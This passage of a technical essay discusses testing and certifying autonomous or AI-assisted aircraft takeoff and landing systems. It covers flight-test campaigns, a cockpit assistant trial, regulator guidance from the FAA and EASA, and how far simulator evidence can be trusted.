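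The team first rehearsed landings at a safe height, where an error would not cause the aircraft to hit the ground. These rehearsals showed that the control system was following the right sequence, but they could not reproduce ground effect. The team then flew real approaches, breaking them off at lower and lower heights until they were ready to land. Engine-failure tests have the same difficulty. To protect the crew, the FAA allows manufacturers to record the hands-off engine failure at a safe altitude, with the aircraft set up as for takeoff, but the recording then does not include the ground's effect on the aircraft.

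Pipistrel's crewed aircraft differed from the uncrewed version in mass and balance, and it lacked the final system's full redundancy. The team restricted the early landing tests to light winds without gusts and used the longest and widest runway in Slovenia. The talk doesn't report any takeoffs with an engine failure, which would end the flight in a single-engine aircraft.

Ribbit, a Canadian company, tested automatic taxiing, takeoff, flight and landing on another two-seat aircraft. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The team flew every test in simulation first. The tests covered summer and winter, with crosswinds up to the highest that the original aircraft had demonstrated. The engineers used some flights to measure how the aircraft responded to control movements, so that they could model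 it better in simulation, and others to refine the controller's settings.

The study also found a problem that would not show up in a simulator without a pilot. Just after liftoff, when the system switched from the control method for the takeoff run to the one for the climb, any sudden nose-down movement worried the safety pilot, even when it was objectively safe. The pilot kept a hand near the system's disconnect switch throughout the takeoff run and initial climb. An agent that makes such movements could meet every path criterion in simulation and still have its takeoffs interrupted by the safety pilot.

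Wang and colleagues asked three engineers and two pilots to rate their trust after the tests, using videos and flight data. The participants had carried out the tests themselves, so hindsight may have influenced their ratings. The study reports trends in the crew's trust but no failure rate for the takeoffs.

A Stanford University group led by Mykel Kochenderfer, who also worked on the taxiing stress tests described earlier, has moved an assistant for pilots from the simulator into an aircraft. Hickman reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that the assistant runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists for guidance during an emergency, but doesn't fly the aircraft. The researchers first used a full-motion simulator to create failures too dangerous to attempt in flight. Twenty-four pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School then flew a Learjet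 25 through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without.

The tests measured workload, decisions and the pilots' ability to diagnose confusing faults. The team was still analysing the results when the article appeared, so the tests don't yet show whether the simulator benefits carried over to flight. One pilot on the test team said the flights helped him understand which information people trusted and what they asked under pressure. The assistant returns guidance within seconds, which may help a crew already climbing away but is too slow for an engine failure just before V1.

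### What regulators ask of machine learning

Regulators have traditionally certified aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will be responsible for them. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2021), Costello and Xu wrote that no approved process existed for certifying an autonomous aircraft to perform tasks reserved for qualified pilots. They distinguish automation, which carries out predetermined responses, from autonomy, which can respond to situations its programmers did not anticipate. A system that always brakes when an engine fails below V1 is automated in this sense, even if nobody is on board.

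Costello and Xu's example was a naval helicopter that chooses its own landing place. A pilot learning this task completes 17 training events and 36 flight hours, then has to earn a commanding officer's trust. A controller can't qualify that way, so Costello and Xu turned the pilot's procedure into formal requirements and checked them with a theorem prover. Their controller may choose freely inside a defined envelope, but at the edge it has to return to predetermined behaviour. The run-time monitor could enforce such an envelope for a takeoff agent.

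EASA's guidance on machine learning is more specific and includes the requirements for coverage and separate test data described earlier, though the part on systems that work without a human is still a proposal. Simulation can supply much of the evidence EASA asks for, but the developer also has to show that the simulated data represent real operations.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which continue to change. It favours introducing AI gradually, so that experience with less critical uses can inform approval of more critical ones. The roadmap doesn't replace the airworthiness rules. A developer working with either regulator would be wise to agree on the role of simulation before running the tests, because evidence from an unsuitable simulator can't be made suitable afterwards.

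### How much credit simulation deserves

Many engine-out scenarios can realistically be tested only in a simulator. No responsible test team will cut an engine at V1 hundreds of times on wet runways in strong crosswinds, and training flights with deliberate engine cuts have killed people.

Critics can object that the simulator is least trustworthy in the cases where this argument is most persuasive. Supporters might reply that engineers can measure the parts separately, for instance with a braking test on a wet runway and an engine test on a stand, and combine the results in the model. That works when the effects simply add together, but they don't when a tyre brakes and steers at once, so the model also needs checks of combined effects, perhaps first at low speed.

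The use of simulators in pilot training only partly supports giving a learned agent credit for simulator results. A regulator may accept a pilot who has trained for a new aircraft entirely in a simulator, but that pilot usually has experience of real aircraft and can adapt when something feels different. A learned agent may have no experience outside the simulator. If the simulated nosewheel never shakes, the agent might treat the first real vibration as a fault and reject the takeoff.

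Costello and Xu also note that autonomous systems are too complex to test under every known condition. This objection applies equally to flight tests, which cover far fewer conditions than simulations do. It is a reason to limit where the agent may operate, and to use formal proof and a run-time monitor alongside simulation.

How much weight a simulator result carries for a real aircraft should depend on the claim. For a rule-based agent, results from a simulator with accurate sensor signals and delays are good evidence that the agent makes the right decision before and after V1. The claim that it can stop within 118 m of the runway end on a wet day also needs measured tyre data and some real stops. Claims about steering need flight or high-speed taxi tests with uneven thrust, starting with small differences between the engines.

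Those real tests are most informative if the engineers record the simulator's prediction first. Suppose it predicts a drift of 6 feet, with an expected error of 2 feet, when one engine goes to partial thrust at 60 knots. A real drift of 7 feet would support the model in that condition. If the aircraft drifts 12 feet, the engineers should find out why, correct the model, and repeat every simulated takeoff that depended on it before testing at a higher speed.
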